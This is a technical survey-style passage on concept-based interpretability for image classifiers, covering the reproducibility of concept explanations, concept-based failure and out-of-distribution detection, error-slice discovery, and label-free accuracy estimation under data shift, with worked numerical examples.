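1. *Repeat the method with new random choices.* Keep the network and images fixed, and run the method about 15 times. The spread of the results is the baseline for the next two steps. It needs measuring for each concept, because *ConceptSMILE* (2026) found that some concepts in eye images were much more reproducible than others when the same image was analysed again. If CAVs vary too much, use at least 60 examples of the concept and more random examples. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the variance of a CAV falls roughly as $1/N$ with $N$ random examples, so halving the standard deviation takes four times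 as many.
2. *Change the probe dataset.* Compare two random halves of the same dataset, then compare it with another dataset. The dataset is a problem only if the second difference is clearly larger. If a concept is rare in one dataset, treat its importance there as unknown.
3. *Change the concepts.* Add some that cannot be relevant, and remove near-duplicates. With a discovery method, change the number of concepts. It counts against the explanation if irrelevant concepts outrank the important ones, or if removing a near-duplicate reverses a concept's effect.
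4. *Retrain the network*, if the conclusion is supposed to apply to more than one trained copy. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) offers a good design, although it studied explanations based on words. It trained 200 text classifiers with different seeds, kept those with equivalent accuracy, and compared explanations only for texts on which they all agreed.

Within one network, cosine similarity can show whether two runs found the same directions. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) pairs the directions from two runs and counts a pair as matched if its similarity is above 0.7. By this standard, 93.3% of the concepts in an SAE with 15 entries matched between runs, compared with about 30% reported for large SAEs. A low similarity calls for checking whether both directions respond to the same images and have the same effect on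 the prediction.

Cosine similarity doesn't work between retrained networks, because the same position in a layer can mean something different in each. An analyst can instead run both networks on the same images and compare the concept coefficients, or compare the sign and rank of each concept's effect.

A significant sign reversal is the most serious failure, because it contradicts the claim that the concept raises the class score. A rank change matters if it moves a concept into or out of the short list that people see. Smaller changes matter only if they exceed the baseline from the first step.

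Agreement between five networks is modest evidence. If one network in ten reversed the effect, all five would still agree 59% of the time, and an analyst would need 29 networks to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one reversal. A hospital that uses a single trained network may not need its explanation to hold for other copies, but it would have to recheck the explanation each time it retrained the network.

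## Using concepts to detect wrong predictions and groups of errors

The concepts that explain a prediction can also help to judge whether it is right. If tyres are usually among the concepts behind a network's correct "police van" predictions, a "police van" prediction without tyres is suspect. Such warnings are easier to test than explanations, because researchers can compare the warnings with the network's actual errors even if they disagree about what a concept means.

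Suppose 90% of a network's "police van" predictions are correct, and a tyre concept is active in 95% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. The concept is then inactive in $0.9 \times 0.05 = 4.5\%$ of the predictions that are correct and $0.1 \times 0.6 = 6\%$ that are wrong, as shares of all "police van" predictions. When the concept is inactive, the chance of an error rises from 10% to $6/10.5$, or 57%. This works only if the concept is rarer among the errors, so the tyre concept can't help detect ambulances misclassified as police vans, because ambulances have tyres too.

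### Why confidence is not enough

Classifiers already provide a simple warning sign, which is a low probability for the predicted class. A function called softmax turns the logits $s_c$ into probabilities, and the highest one is the *maximum softmax probability* (MSP):

$$\mathrm{MSP} = \max_c \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}} .$$

Networks are often too confident. For one classifier in *ShiftGuard* (2026), the average maximum softmax probability (MSP) was 0.981, but only 92.4% of the predictions were correct. An overconfident network's errors can still be detected if they have lower confidence than its correct predictions. For example, a threshold of 0.97 would separate correct predictions at 0.99 from wrong ones at 0.95. Errors are difficult to detect when they have the same confidence as correct predictions.

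*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) points out that no score calculated from the logits can detect a change in the activation that leaves the logits the same. For example, if every class has a weight of zero for the third number in a layer, the activations $(3, 0.5, 0)$ and $(3, 0.5, 9)$ produce identical logits. A 9 in that position might occur only in strange images, which a method that uses the activations could detect but the maximum softmax probability (MSP) could not.

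According to *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026), careful evaluations have found that more elaborate scores rarely detect misclassifications better than MSP. Using information from inside the network does not always help. In *ShiftGuard*, adding a measure of distance in activation space to two confidence scores lowered the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.923 to 0.881. The AUROC is the chance that a random correct prediction gets a higher score than a random wrong one.

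### ORCA: ranking concepts from a list

Nguyen, Li and Peng (2025), in *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts*, use concepts to estimate the confidence of CLIP, the model that compares images with text. They call their method ORCA, for Ordinal Ranking of Concept Activation. It has four steps:

1. List $K$ visual concepts for each class, such as "humps on back" for a camel. For datasets with few classes, the researchers asked the language model GPT-3.5 for suggestions and picked the 10 most distinctive by hand. For ImageNet, they took 25 per class from an existing collection, choosing those that best matched the class's images.
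2. Calculate the similarity between the image and every concept of every class. With 1,000 classes and 25 concepts each, that makes 25,000 scores.
3. Sort the scores and keep the top $K$ concepts.
4. Predict the class with the most concepts in the top $K$, and use its share of them as the confidence.

This basic version is ORCA-B. A second version, ORCA-R, gives more weight to higher-ranked concepts. The concept in position $i$ has the weight

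$$w_i = \frac{\log(K - i + 2)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \log(K - j + 2)},$$

and the confidence is the total weight of the predicted class's concepts.

With $K = 3$, the weights are about 0.44, 0.35 and 0.22. If the top three concepts belong to "van", "truck" and "van", ORCA-B predicts "van" with a confidence of 0.67 and ORCA-R with 0.65. If the order is "truck", "van", "van", ORCA-B still gives 0.67, but ORCA-R gives only 0.56.

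#### What the reported improvements mean

Nguyen and colleagues report that ORCA cuts the false positive rate by 3.7% on ImageNet and 9% on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images. This rate is the share of wrong predictions that pass a threshold set to let through 95% of the correct ones. The table gives the rates in percent for CLIP's ViT-B/32 version. "Zero-shot" means CLIP compares each image with the class names without further training. DescCLIP, an earlier method, uses concept lists like ORCA's but averages the similarities for each class.

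| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | EuroSAT | RESISC45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP with MSP | 58.66 | 71.09 | 72.91 | 80.24 | 80.35 |
| DescCLIP with MSP | 58.77 | 67.38 | 71.34 | 77.54 | 82.25 |
| ORCA-B | 50.52 | 67.35 | 69.19 | 77.80 | 86.31 |
| ORCA-R | 52.70 | 67.00 | 71.70 | 71.29 | 76.52 |

The reported cuts come from different versions of ORCA. Compared with zero-shot CLIP with MSP, ORCA-B lowers the ImageNet rate by 3.72 percentage points, and ORCA-R lowers the EuroSAT rate by 8.95. Compared with DescCLIP, the cuts are 2.15 and 6.25 points. The comparison with DescCLIP is the better test of the ranking because both methods use concepts.

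On each dataset, one of the two versions has the lowest rate, but neither is consistently better than DescCLIP, and a user would have to choose between them in advance. With CLIP's ResNet-101 model, neither version beat DescCLIP on the two satellite datasets. ORCA-B can also give only a few different confidence values, at most 25 on ImageNet, so many images tie and the rate depends heavily on where the ties fall. Its AUROC on ImageNet was 80.77%, the same as DescCLIP's.

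The methods also make different predictions. On EuroSAT, zero-shot CLIP was right for 41% of the images and ORCA-R for 50%, so they were not detecting the same errors. Even with ORCA-B on ImageNet, about 69% of the wrong predictions pass the threshold, which is far too many for users to rely on the unflagged predictions.

The concepts help explain some errors. In one photograph, CLIP misclassified a ship as a car, apparently because of a nearby road. The top concepts included "four wheels" and "road vehicle" for cars but also "cargo area" and "trailer" for trucks, and this mixture lowered ORCA's confidence. However, ORCA gets its concepts from text instead of discovering them inside the network, so it can miss a cue that nobody thought to list. It also requires a model that can compare images with text.

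### Detecting failures with discovered concepts

Two of ORCA's three developers later worked on a method that uses discovered concepts. *Medical AI Encodes a "Feeling of Error"* (Ma, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that outlines tumours in medical scans. An outline counts as a failure if it overlaps too little with the one an expert drew.

One method trains a sparse autoencoder with 1,536 concepts at each of six layers, giving 9,216 concept coefficients. A second model, made of many small decision trees, learns from labelled successes and failures to predict failure from these coefficients. On prostate scans, failures had fewer and weaker active concepts than successes. In one example, a concept that matched tumours was strongly active in a successful case and barely active in a failure, while concepts for the surrounding anatomy were active in both.

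On Prostate158, a dataset not used in its training, the detector had an AUROC of 73.6%, compared with 48.0% to 53.1% for four confidence scores. Its false positive rate was 64.4%, compared with at least 97.8% for the confidence scores.

The advantage is large, but the comparison favours the new method because the concept detector learns from labelled failures, while the confidence scores need no training. One baseline, MSP, had an AUROC of exactly 50.0%, possibly because almost every scan has some pixel that the model classifies with near certainty. A classifier trained on the raw activations would be a fairer comparison and would show whether the concepts themselves help. Ma and colleagues also found that some of the most predictive concepts had no meaning a person could recognise. A doctor can still use these to spot outlines that may be wrong, but not to understand what is wrong with them.

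### Explaining detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Some inputs belong to none of a network's classes. For example, an animal classifier will still name an animal when given a photograph of an empty beach. An *out-of-distribution detector* is meant to flag such inputs, usually by calculating a score from the network's activations or logits. *Concept-based Explanations for Out-of-Distribution Detectors* (Choi, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) uses concepts to explain what these detectors respond to.

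They start with the concept discovery method of Yeh and colleagues, which rebuilds activations from concept scores and checks whether the classifier still predicts the correct label. Rebuilding can leave the predicted class unchanged but alter the detector's output. Suppose a network assigns "dolphin" a probability of 0.5 for a photograph of empty sea, and the detector flags anything below 0.7. If the rebuilt activation raises the probability to 0.9, the predicted class is still "dolphin", but the detector no longer flags the photograph. The original method does nothing to prevent this, because it learns only from familiar images and their labels.

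To measure the problem, Choi and colleagues define *detection completeness*:

$$\eta_{\text{det}} = \frac{\sup_g \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{rebuilt}} - 0.5}{\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{original}} - 0.5} .$$

Here AUROC measures how well the detector separates familiar from unfamiliar images, and $g$ is the network that rebuilds the activations. If rebuilding lowers the AUROC from 0.9 to 0.8, detection completeness is $0.3/0.4 = 0.75$.

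One study tested a classifier of 50 kinds of animal, using photographs of places as the unfamiliar images. The concepts found with the original discovery method had a completeness of 0.977 for the classifier, but only 0.774 for a detector that used maximum softmax probability (MSP) and 0.671 for Energy, a detector that combines all the logits into one score.

Their new objective keeps the original reward for correct labels and the original term for coherent, distinct concepts, $R$, then adds three terms:

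$$\max_{D,\,g}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log h_y(g(v(x)))\big] + \lambda_1 R - \lambda_2 J_{\text{norm}} - \lambda_3 J_{\text{mse}} + \lambda_4 J_{\text{sep}} .$$

$J_{\text{norm}}$ is the squared difference between the original and rebuilt activations. $J_{\text{mse}}$ is the squared difference between the detector's scores on the original and rebuilt activations, for both familiar and unfamiliar images. $J_{\text{sep}}$ measures how well the concept scores separate the images that the detector accepts from those it flags. The objective therefore requires a training set of unfamiliar images, for which Choi and colleagues used a general collection of photographs.

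Detection completeness rose to 0.960 for MSP and 0.943 for Energy. Leaving out $J_{\text{sep}}$ raised the Energy value further, to 0.965, so the term can make the explanation clearer but less complete. If training with this term selects concepts that differ between accepted and flagged images, a clear difference in the final charts does not show that the detector relies on those concepts.

### Comparing a prediction with the usual profile of its class

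Choi and colleagues explain individual decisions by comparing an image's concept scores with the average for familiar images predicted as the same class. For example, the Energy detector wrongly accepted as familiar a photograph of a place that the network had classified as "collie". The mistake was understandable because the picture did contain something furry, and its score for a concept resembling furry dog skin was as high as in real collie photographs.

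Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, turn this comparison into a detector of their own, *Prototypical Concept-based Explanations* (PCX). For each training image, PCX calculates how much each concept contributed to the class score. The researchers use single neurons as concepts, although the method also works with discovered directions. PCX then describes the contributions $\nu$ for class $k$ as a mixture of several bell-shaped clusters:

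$$p_k(\nu) = \sum_i \lambda_i \, \mathcal{N}(\nu;\, \mu_i, \Sigma_i) .$$

The centre $\mu_i$ of each cluster is a *prototype*, one typical way of recognising the class. For flamingos, one prototype represents birds standing in water. A new prediction is unusual if $\log p_k(\nu)$ is low, and the difference $\nu - \mu_i$ shows which concepts contributed more or less than usual.

Suppose "red" contributes 0.4 on average to a flamingo prediction, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and "water" contributes 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.3. In a new photograph, red contributes 0.1 and water 0.5. Both differ from the prototype by 0.3, which is three standard deviations for red but only one for water. If the two contributions vary independently, the low value for red reduces the log-likelihood nine times as much as the high value for water.

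On networks trained to recognise birds, PCX separated birds from unrelated images with an average AUROC of 98.0%, compared with 92.0% for MSP. On two more general datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Energy did slightly better. In a separate test on similar animal classes, contributions worked better than average activations, with AUROCs of 71% to 83% across three networks, compared with 56% to 61%.

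A newer method makes a similar comparison with discovered concepts. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, train sparse autoencoders at several layers and store the average coefficients for each class. The score for a new image is the cosine similarity between its coefficients $z_l$ and the average $\mu_{\hat c,l}$ for the predicted class, averaged over the layers $L$:

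$$S(x) = \frac{1}{|L|} \sum_{l \in L} \frac{z_l \cdot \mu_{\hat c,l}}{\lVert z_l \rVert \, \lVert \mu_{\hat c,l} \rVert} .$$

With a vision transformer, the method's average AUROC over eight datasets of unfamiliar images was 92.4%, compared with 89.4% for the next best method. Most of the improvement came from images very unlike ImageNet photographs, such as handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The method tied with the best competitor on one of the two hardest datasets and led by 0.1 points on the other. With a ResNet-50, its average lead was only 0.3 points.

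These profiles measure whether a prediction is typical, not whether it is correct. A real flamingo with pale feathers may look unusual, while an error that follows the network's normal pattern will look typical. Dreyer and colleagues found an example in a network that associated blur with the class "Windsor tie" because many training pictures of that class were blurry. PCX scored an unrelated blurry photograph as a typical tie. Looking at the prototype revealed the flaw, but the automatic score did not. This may help explain why, in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, scores designed for unfamiliar inputs consistently do worse than MSP at detecting ordinary misclassifications.

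### CB-SLICE: finding groups of errors

To fix a network, a developer needs to know which errors have a common cause. An *error slice* is a group of similar inputs on which a model often fails, such as land birds photographed on water. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) finds these groups in concept bottleneck models using misclassified validation images.

The first step selects the concepts that most affect the predictions. For concept $i$ with predicted probability $\hat c_i$, the method sets the concept to absent and then to present, and measures how far the class probabilities $\hat y$ move:

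$$T_i = (1 - \hat c_i)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat y_{c_i = 0} \,\|\, \hat y) + \hat c_i\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat y_{c_i = 1} \,\|\, \hat y) .$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the difference between two sets of probabilities. CB-SLICE averages $T_i$ over the errors in each true class and keeps the concepts with the highest values.

The first step may miss confident mistakes about concepts, because its score weights each change by the model's own estimate of whether the concept is present. Suppose a bird classifier gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.9 if a concept is present, 0.1 if it is absent, and 0.5 if the model is undecided about the concept. The concept's score is about 0.37 if the model is undecided, but only about 0.02 if the model is 99% sure that the concept is present, even if the concept is actually absent and this mistake caused the wrong prediction.

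The second step clusters the misclassified images by their logits for the selected concepts, using a Gaussian mixture model as PCX does. Two extra terms in the training objective favor clusters whose members share true concepts and predicted concepts. Each cluster should then contain one kind of mistake, such as small birds that the model predicts to be medium-sized. The third step changes one concept at a time to find those that most affect which cluster an image belongs to, and uses them to describe the cluster.

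There may be many clusters, so Konforti and colleagues also rank them. A cluster ranks higher if its images receive the same wrong label and have similar concept logits, and lower if it contains very few images.

#### Results on four benchmarks

Each benchmark has known groups on which a model is likely to fail. These include birds on unusual backgrounds in Waterbirds, men with blonde hair in CelebA, and cats outdoors and dogs indoors in MetaShift. In MNIST-Sum, where the model adds two handwritten digits, most pairs of ones are red, so pairs of ones that aren't red form one such group.

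The table compares CB-SLICE with the best result from five other methods on bottleneck models trained in two stages, first on concepts and then on labels. *Precision@10* is the share of a cluster's ten most typical images that belong to the matching known group. *Purity* is the share of all images in the cluster that belong to that group.

| | Precision@10, CB-SLICE | Precision@10, best other | Purity, CB-SLICE | Purity, best other |
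|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| CelebA | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| MetaShift | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| MNIST-Sum | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.56 |

CB-SLICE does best in every comparison except one, where it roughly ties. Part of its lead probably comes from using only misclassified images, as Konforti and colleagues acknowledge. If land birds on water make up 5% of all images but half of the errors, even a random group of errors would have a purity of 0.5. Running the other methods on only the misclassified images would show how much the concepts add.

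The benchmarks also supply the concepts that CB-SLICE needs. The Waterbirds model has labels for the background, and the MNIST-Sum model has a concept for "red". Without a concept for the cause of an error, the method might still group the images, but it could not name the cause.

CB-SLICE also found groups of errors that nobody had planned. In one, the model read the right-hand digit 3 as a 2 and gave the sum as 5 instead of 6. In another, it predicted "medium size" for land birds and classified them as water birds. About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data are water birds, so this mistake could easily change the predicted label. But the bird concepts are CUB's species-level labels, so the model may be inferring size from the species, as in Saralajew and colleagues' audit.

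Some errors occurred even though all the concepts in a group's description were correct. For pairs of ones that were not red, the model recognised both digits but gave the wrong sum, because it had rarely seen that combination in training. Correcting the concept predictions would not help here, but adding more examples of the combination might.

CB-SLICE works only with concept bottleneck models, and it needs accurate concept labels that cover the causes of the errors. To use it on an ordinary classifier, a developer would first have to train a bottleneck model, possibly on top of the existing network. The new model may make different mistakes, so the developer would need to check any group CB-SLICE finds against the original classifier's errors.

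## Using concepts to estimate accuracy without labels

*Label-free accuracy estimation* estimates the share of a network's predictions that are correct on a set of unlabelled images, using only those images and an older labelled set. Suppose a network learned to recognise police vans from press photographs, and a city wants to run it on traffic cameras. The developer has thousands of camera images, but nobody has labelled them. A warning about one prediction, or a list of groups that the network often gets wrong, does not tell the developer how often the network will be right on these images.

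Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Entropic Projection Alignment* that no method can estimate accuracy without labels if the new data can differ from the old without restriction. Every method has to assume that something stays the same. A common assumption is *covariate shift*, in which the mix of images changes but the correct label for any particular image does not. Karmacharya and colleagues call a change in the correct labels *semantic shift*. If the city began to count private security vans as police vans, the network's accuracy would change, but unlabelled images could not reveal it.

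### Estimates from confidence

The simplest estimate is the network's average confidence. If the maximum softmax probability (MSP) averages 0.9 on the new images, the estimated accuracy is 90%. This is usually too high, because modern networks tend to be overconfident. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) reviews several corrections, all of which adjust the confidence until the estimate matches the known accuracy on the labelled data.

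*Temperature scaling* divides every logit by a number $T$ before calculating the probabilities. With two classes and logits of 2 and 0, the network's confidence is 0.88. Setting $T = 2$ lowers it to 0.73. The developer chooses the $T$ that makes average confidence match accuracy on the labelled images, then uses the same $T$ on the new images.

*Average thresholded confidence* (ATC), from *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022), counts images instead of averaging probabilities. It looks for a threshold $t$ such that the share of labelled images with confidence above $t$ equals the accuracy on those images. With $q_j$ for the confidence on new image $j$ and $m$ new images, the estimate is

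$$\hat A_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[q_j > t] .$$

If the network is right for 87 of 100 labelled images, the threshold $t$ lies just below the 87 highest confidences. If only 70 of 100 new images have confidences above $t$, the estimated accuracy is 70%. The estimate is correct as long as the number of images above the threshold equals the number the network gets right, even if they are not the same images. But if the traffic cameras make the network confidently wrong, the estimate stays high.

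Three papers from 2026 propose different ways to improve such estimates. Li and colleagues' tool, MOVAL, adjusts confidence separately for each class. A network trained mostly on one class tends to assign other classes' images to it, so its predictions of the common class are overconfident and those of rare classes underconfident. Suppose a network predicts a common class for 900 of 1,000 labelled images, with 80% accuracy, and a rare class for the other 100, with 95% accuracy. Its overall accuracy is 81.5%, and a single adjustment could bring average confidence to 81.5% in both groups. If the rare class then makes up half the predictions on new data, and each group's accuracy stays the same, the true accuracy is 87.5%. Separate adjustments would estimate this correctly, but the single adjustment would still give 81.5%.

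MOVAL can also combine several kinds of confidence score and estimate measures other than accuracy. These other measures matter in medicine because if 99% of scans are healthy, a model that labels every scan "healthy" is 99% accurate but finds no disease. Across six tasks and 6,572 test settings, Li and colleagues report that MOVAL's estimation error was 43% lower than that of earlier methods in real-world classification, and over 50% lower in outlining regions of images.

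*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that existing methods use evidence only from the model under test, whose predictions become biased when the data changes. It adds evidence from a large general-purpose model that performs well on many kinds of data. This should help most when the two models make different mistakes.

Amoukou and colleagues make little use of confidence and instead reweight the labelled data to resemble the new data. On tabular data, they report error estimates 30% to 70% better than those of competing methods. The published improvements do not show which of the three approaches is best, because each team chose its own competing methods and kind of data.

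### Reweighting by concept

There seems to be no published study that feeds TCAV scores or automatically discovered concepts into an accuracy estimate. Concepts do, however, fit easily into the kind of reweighting that pollsters use when their sample contains too many people from one group. Divide the images into groups $g$ by the concepts they contain. If $q_g$ is a group's share of the new data and $A_g$ is the network's accuracy on that group in the labelled data, then

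$$\hat A_{\text{new}} = \sum_g q_g \, A_g .$$

Suppose a network is right for 95% of images with a police logo and 55% of those without one. If 80% of the labelled images have a logo, its accuracy on them is $0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.55 = 0.87$. The traffic cameras often photograph vans from the front, so the logo appears in only 30% of the new images. Estimated accuracy falls to $0.3 \times 0.95 + 0.7 \times 0.55 = 0.67$.

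The weighted accuracy on the labelled images is also 67% when each image's weight is its group's share of the new data divided by its group's share of the labelled data. Images with a logo get a weight of $0.3/0.8 = 0.375$, and the others get $0.7/0.2 = 3.5$.

The estimate is right only if the accuracy within each group stays the same. For a single group, Amoukou and colleagues state the condition that the data changes only in how common the group is, while the error rates inside and outside the group stay roughly constant. If many of the camera images were taken at night, for example, accuracy on images without a logo could drop from 55% to 40%. The true accuracy would then be 56.5%, about ten points below the estimate.

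A concept that never occurs in the labelled data is also a problem, because accuracy on it can't be measured. Even a concept that is only rare there makes the estimate unreliable. In a labelled set of 250 images, only 50 would lack the logo, so the 55% accuracy for that group would have a standard error of about seven percentage points. Since the group makes up 70% of the new data, the final estimate would have a standard error of about five points.

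TCAV scores cannot replace the group accuracies, because a concept may raise the score for "police van" just as much in wrong predictions as in right ones. They cannot supply the shares either, because they measure a concept's effect, not how often it occurs. Concept coefficients are better suited to estimating the shares, because a developer can count the images in which a coefficient exceeds some threshold. Importance scores may still help the developer decide which concepts to leave out. For example, every camera image might have a watermark that only one in a thousand labelled images has. Grouping by watermark would then make the whole estimate depend on a few labelled images. If the network ignores watermarks, the developer can leave that concept out without making the estimate less accurate.

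### Tests with hand-made groups

The closest published method to this formula is *Mandoline* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2021), in which users define groups by writing simple yes-or-no rules for the ways they expect the data to change. For a classifier of film reviews, one rule might check whether a review contains the word "not".

Ten such rules divide the data into up to 1,024 combinations, many of which will contain no labelled examples. Mandoline therefore does not estimate a separate weight for each combination. If $\phi(x)$ lists the answers to the rules for example $x$, along with the products of any pairs that the user considers related, the weight is

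$$w(x) \propto \exp\big(\delta \cdot \phi(x)\big),$$

and an algorithm finds the numbers $\delta$ that make the reweighted labelled data most like the new data. Amoukou and colleagues derive weights of the same form from a different starting point. They look for the smallest overall change to the labelled data that gives it the same averages as the new data. When the rules make no mistakes, the two methods solve the same optimisation problem and differ only in what they put into $\phi$. *Entropic Projection Alignment* concentrates on tables because their columns already have meanings. Concept coefficients would turn each image into a row of such a table.

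Chen and colleagues compared Mandoline with several alternatives. The table gives the average error, in percentage points, of three estimates. The second method trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, then gives more weight to the old inputs that look new.

| | Faces, more of them blurry | Online comments, different identity groups mentioned | Sentence pairs from new genres |
|---|---|---|---|
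| Accuracy on the labelled data, unadjusted | 1.74 | 1.62 | 6.2 |
| Weights from an old-or-new classifier | 0.53 | 0.03 | 5.5 |
| Mandoline | 0.16 | 0.12 | 3.6 |

In the first task, a ResNet-50 classified faces as male or female. It was right for 97.5% of clear pictures and 91% of blurry ones. Blurry pictures rose from 1% of the labelled data to 30% of the new data, so the formula gives an estimated accuracy of $0.7 \times 97.5 + 0.3 \times 91 = 95.55\%$. The actual accuracy was 95.6%. This shows that the arithmetic works, but the test was easy because the researchers created the shift by changing the share of blurry pictures, and gave Mandoline the human labels for blur.

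The test on sentence pairs is more realistic because nobody could list everything that differed between the two collections. The models had to classify whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Across eight models, Mandoline's accuracy estimates were off by at most 5.9 points, while the unadjusted accuracy was off by up to 15.6. But this test grouped the pairs by the model's predicted class and uncertainty, so the result supports grouping by confidence more than grouping by concept.

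Another experiment shows that a missing concept can make the estimate much less accurate. In the new data, the second sentence of each pair reused words from the first. The labelled data contained few such pairs in which the second sentence did not follow from the first. With a single rule that checked for reused words, the average error of the accuracy estimate was 16.9 points. Adding rules for likely non-implications and sentence structure reduced it to 6.9, and adding the model's uncertainty reduced it to 5.9. It fell to 0.6 only after Chen and colleagues added the output of an old-or-new classifier, which is not a concept a person would recognise.

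### Discovering which concepts changed

With discovered concepts, nobody would have to guess in advance how the data will change. *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to measure which concepts occur in a dataset. It trains the SAE on CLIP's activations for ImageNet pictures, so the concepts are CLIP's rather than those of the classifiers it later tests.

ConceptScope first separates the concepts that define a class from those that only accompany it. For each concept, it hides the region where the concept is active, then hides everything else, and checks how well the picture still matches the class name according to CLIP. With $P$ for the match on the whole picture, $P_{-c}$ without the concept and $P_c$ with only the concept, the score for one picture is

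$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{P}{P_{-c}} + \frac{P_c}{P}\right),$$

and ConceptScope averages this over the class. Suppose a picture of a sea turtle has a match of 0.30. If the match is 0.20 without the shell and 0.27 with only the shell, the shell's score is $(1.5 + 0.9)/2 = 1.2$. If it is 0.29 without the sand and 0.15 with only the sand, the sand scores about 0.77. Concepts with unusually high scores for the class are *target* concepts. Among the rest, those that are unusually strong in the class's images are *bias* concepts. About 75% of ImageNet's pictures of leatherback sea turtles show a beach, which makes the beach a bias concept for that class.

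Choi and Lim then divided each class's test images into four groups by whether the target and bias concepts were stronger or weaker than in the average training image of the class. They measured the accuracy of 34 ImageNet classifiers on each group. Accuracy was highest when both kinds of concept were strong, lower when only the target concepts were strong, lower again when only the bias concepts were strong, and lowest when both were weak. The order was the same on ImageNet-Sketch, a collection of drawings of the same classes.

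Accuracy differs between these groups, as reweighting requires, but ConceptScope does not estimate accuracy without labels. Choi and Lim used the correct labels to calculate each group's accuracy and to decide which class average to compare an image with. On unlabelled data, a developer would have to use the predicted class instead, and so would compare each misclassified image with the wrong class average.

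The drawings also show a limit of the formula. Images with strong target concepts made up most of both datasets, yet accuracy was generally lower on the drawings. Much of the drop therefore probably occurred within the groups, and reweighting the accuracies from photographs would miss it. For example, a network that relies on skin texture can misclassify a drawing of a hippopotamus even if the drawing has all the right parts.

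An older method uses concepts to detect that the data has changed, without estimating the effect on accuracy. Wijaya, Kazhdan and colleagues (2021), in *Failing Conceptually*, take up the idea of human-understandable concepts from the ACE paper, but their concepts come from a concept bottleneck model trained on labels. The method, Concept Bottleneck Shift Detection, predicts the concepts for old and new images and runs a statistical test on each one to see whether its distribution has changed. If $t_i$ is the test statistic for concept $i$, that concept's share of the change is

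$$\mathrm{CSS}_i = \frac{t_i}{\sum_l t_l} .$$

If the statistics for size, shape, horizontal position and vertical position are 0.30, 0.04, 0.03 and 0.03, size has a score of 0.75. The scores always add up to 1, even when nothing has changed, so they are meaningful only after a test has found a significant difference.

Wijaya and colleagues tested the method on two collections of simple computer-generated shapes. The method correctly identified size as the most affected concept when they changed the shapes' sizes, and position when they moved the shapes. Methods that use only the classifier's output often missed such changes. A classifier that names shapes needs little information about their positions, so its output may stay the same when they move.

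A detected shift does not necessarily mean that accuracy has fallen. If the classifier recognises a heart anywhere in the picture, moving the hearts changes the data but not the accuracy. Testing a large dictionary of concepts also produces false positives. With 32,000 concepts and a significance level of 5%, about 1,600 would appear to have changed by chance even if none had changed. Dividing the significance level by the number of concepts prevents this but makes small changes hard to detect.

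### When the detector misses concepts

Reweighting depends on knowing how common each concept is in the new data. Suppose the logo detector works perfectly on the press photographs but misses half the logos in the camera images. It then finds logos in 15% of the images instead of 30%, so the estimate becomes $0.15 \times 0.95 + 0.85 \times 0.55 = 0.61$.

A detector that misses half the logos in both datasets does much more harm, even though it treats the datasets alike. It finds logos in 40% of the press photographs. The other 60% consists of the 40% where it missed a logo and the 20% that have none, so the network's accuracy on this group is $(0.4 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.55)/0.6$, or about 82%. The detector finds no logo in 85% of the camera images, and few of those images contain one, but the formula still assigns them an accuracy of 82%.

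| Logos the detector misses | Estimated accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 67% |
| Half, in the new data only | 61% | 67% |
| Half, in both datasets | 84% | 67% |

Mandoline can correct for such mistakes if the user knows how common they are. In the second row, 15 of every 85 camera images without a detected logo (about 18%) actually have one. Entering that rate restores the correct share of 30%. But the rate depends on the new data, so someone would have to check a sample of camera images for logos. This may be easier than labelling the images if the classes require an expert and the concepts do not.

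The table assumes that logos missed by the detector still improve the network's accuracy. With a discovered concept, both the coefficient and the prediction depend on the network's activations. If blur keeps half the logos from affecting those activations, the network's accuracy on those images may fall to 55%. The actual accuracy would then be 61%, and the estimate would be right even though the detector missed logos that were in the images. A missed concept makes the estimate wrong when the network still uses the information in some other form.

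In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained two kinds of classifier to detect properties of a text from the activations of the 2024 language model Gemma-2-9B. One kind used a few concepts from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), and the other was ordinary logistic regression on all the activations. For eight tasks, they tested both kinds on 300 examples that differed from the training data, such as translated text or text with historical figures replaced by cartoon characters. The SAE classifiers often did worse than logistic regression.

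One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single SAE concept did this almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC on French text was 0.64, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Kantamneni and colleagues translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the concept responded most to English and not at all to French. A developer who used this concept to analyze French texts would conclude that they almost never mention living rooms, although the language model may represent living rooms with other concepts.

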